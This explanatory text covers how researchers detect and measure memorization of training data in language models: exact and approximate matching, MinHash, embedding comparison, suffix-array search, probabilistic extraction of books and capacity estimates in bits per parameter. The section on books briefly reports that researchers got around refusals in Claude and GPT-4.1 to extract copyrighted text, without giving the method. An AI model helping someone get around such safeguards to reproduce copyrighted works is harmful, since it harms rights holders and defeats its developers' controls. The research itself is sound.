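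Any test that requires a long run of matching tokens can miss a copy with small changes. Suppose someone changes every tenth token in a 50-token passage. The longest unchanged run is nine tokens, so a search for runs of ten finds nothing, although 90 percent of the passage is the same. Changing capitalization can disrupt matching even more, because many models split "lipstick" and "LiPsTiCk" into completely different tokens.

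Approximate tests tolerate such changes. One option is edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. This is slow for large collections, so engineers often compare the sets of short runs in two documents, $A$ and $B$, by their overlap:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A 50-token passage contains 46 runs of five tokens. Changing one token in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 41 of their 51 distinct runs, an overlap of 0.80. MinHash estimates this overlap quickly by giving every run a random number and recording the smallest number in each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their overlap, so the share of matches across 100 sets of random numbers is a good estimate.

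Neither kind of test detects a copy that uses different words. "The green lipstick comes in a gold tube" and "its case is golden and the color is green" share hardly any runs of words, but an embedding model may place them close together. A test that compares embeddings can therefore detect paraphrases and translations, but it also matches two independent descriptions of the same lipstick, much as deep image features match two separate photographs of one. Such a test needs a baseline from held-out text on the same subjects. A match can suggest that a model learned a fact, but it doesn't show where the model learned it.

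When a developer publishes the training data, a search tool can compare any output with the whole collection. The tool can list every position in the collection and sort the positions alphabetically by the text that follows. It then finds a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 halvings for a collection of a trillion tokens. This finds every exact copy, including copies in documents the researcher would not have thought to check, but it misses any passage the model pieced together from near-duplicates. A match also shows only that the output resembles a training document, not that the output depends on that document.

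Short optimized prompts often match something by chance. The expected number of times a phrase occurs in a collection is roughly its probability times the number of tokens in the collection. At the Pile's average cross-entropy of 3.7, a phrase of $n$ tokens has a probability of about $e^{-3.7n}$, so a typical five-token phrase should occur about 4.6 times in 500 million tokens. A typical 12-token phrase should occur about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ times, so a full match to one of Thompson and colleagues' prompts is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Common expressions are much more probable than this average suggests. The estimate should use a model that didn't train on the matching passage, because a model that has memorized the passage will give it a high probability and make the match look like a coincidence.

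### Books recovered from language models

Long passages of distinctive prose avoid most of these difficulties. In 2023, Milad Nasr and others extracted exact training text from ChatGPT despite its safeguards. Researchers later extracted entire books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights are public.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* distinguishes two ways of measuring extraction. The usual test lets the model generate one continuation and checks whether it matches the book exactly. Probabilistic extraction instead calculates how likely the model is to generate the correct continuation, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole continuation about 61 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about once in 194 attempts,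 so a test with one attempt would usually miss the memorization. At 0.1 per token, the probability is $10^{-50}$. A single attempt would usually fail in both of the last two cases, so the calculated probability is much more informative.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted text as recovered only when it matched the book nearly exactly over a long stretch. Their best attempts on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered 95.8 percent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced at least 94 percent of each of three other books, one still in copyright and two in the public domain. The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the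 other two models.

Most of their other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less. They tried 11 books in copyright and mainly chose ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so a random selection would probably have given even lower rates. They also used different settings for each model and don't present the results as a ranking. The low figure for GPT-4.1 partly reflects its refusal to continue after the first chapter, so it is weak evidence of how much of the book the weights contain.

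The recovered text was far longer than anything the researchers supplied, so it couldn't have come from the prompts, and nobody could predict a whole novel from its opening. These results are therefore much stronger evidence of memorization than a single sentence produced by a short optimized prompt. But famous novels appear online in many copies and quotations, so the results don't show that the models learned the book from any particular file. Ahmed and colleagues waited 90 days after notifying the companies before publishing, and their method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended.

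### How many bits a model can store

Morris and colleagues measured memorization without trying to extract anything. A good predictor can compress text, since a string with probability $p$ needs only about $-\log_2 p$ bits. They compare the model under study with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. For a text $x$, their measure of what they call unintended memorization works out as

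$$\max\!\left(0,\ \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

If a product description takes 120 bits to encode with the reference model and 30 bits with the model under study, the model under study has memorized 90 bits of it. A correct sum may also take very few bits with the model under study, but a good reference model can add too, so the difference is close to zero. The measure is meant to subtract whatever the model could have produced by generalizing.

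To find out how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. As they increased the amount of data, the total memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable value in the model, usually a weight). Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision didn't go toward memorizing data.

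The number depends on the setup. In a similar experiment, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found that small transformers trained to memorize random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both figures describe what particular training procedures achieved, and a model trained differently might store more.

On real text, the models memorized individual passages until they approached their capacity. As the data grew beyond that point, they memorized less and relied more on general patterns. The toy network that Henighan and colleagues studied also switched from storing examples to storing shared features as its training set grew.

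If 3.6 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model of this size that trained on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over those tokens, its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token, so it could have memorized only a tiny fraction of its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model became better at predicting a batch of ordinary text just after training on it, then gradually returned to about the level of a model that had never seen the text.

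But capacity doesn't have to be spread evenly. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs about 300,000 bits, or roughly a thousandth of 1 percent of that model's capacity. A model could therefore memorize hundreds of famous books while retaining almost nothing specific about most of its training data. A capacity estimate can rule out that a model memorized all of its training data, but it can't show whether a particular optimized text is a copy.

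The measure for individual texts also depends on the reference model. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on a broader collection that included all of the studied model's training data. If the reference model had also memorized the product description, it might need only 30 bits too. The measured memorization would then be zero, and the memorized passage would be counted as general knowledge. A reference model trained on similar text, without that description or its near-duplicates, would avoid this error.
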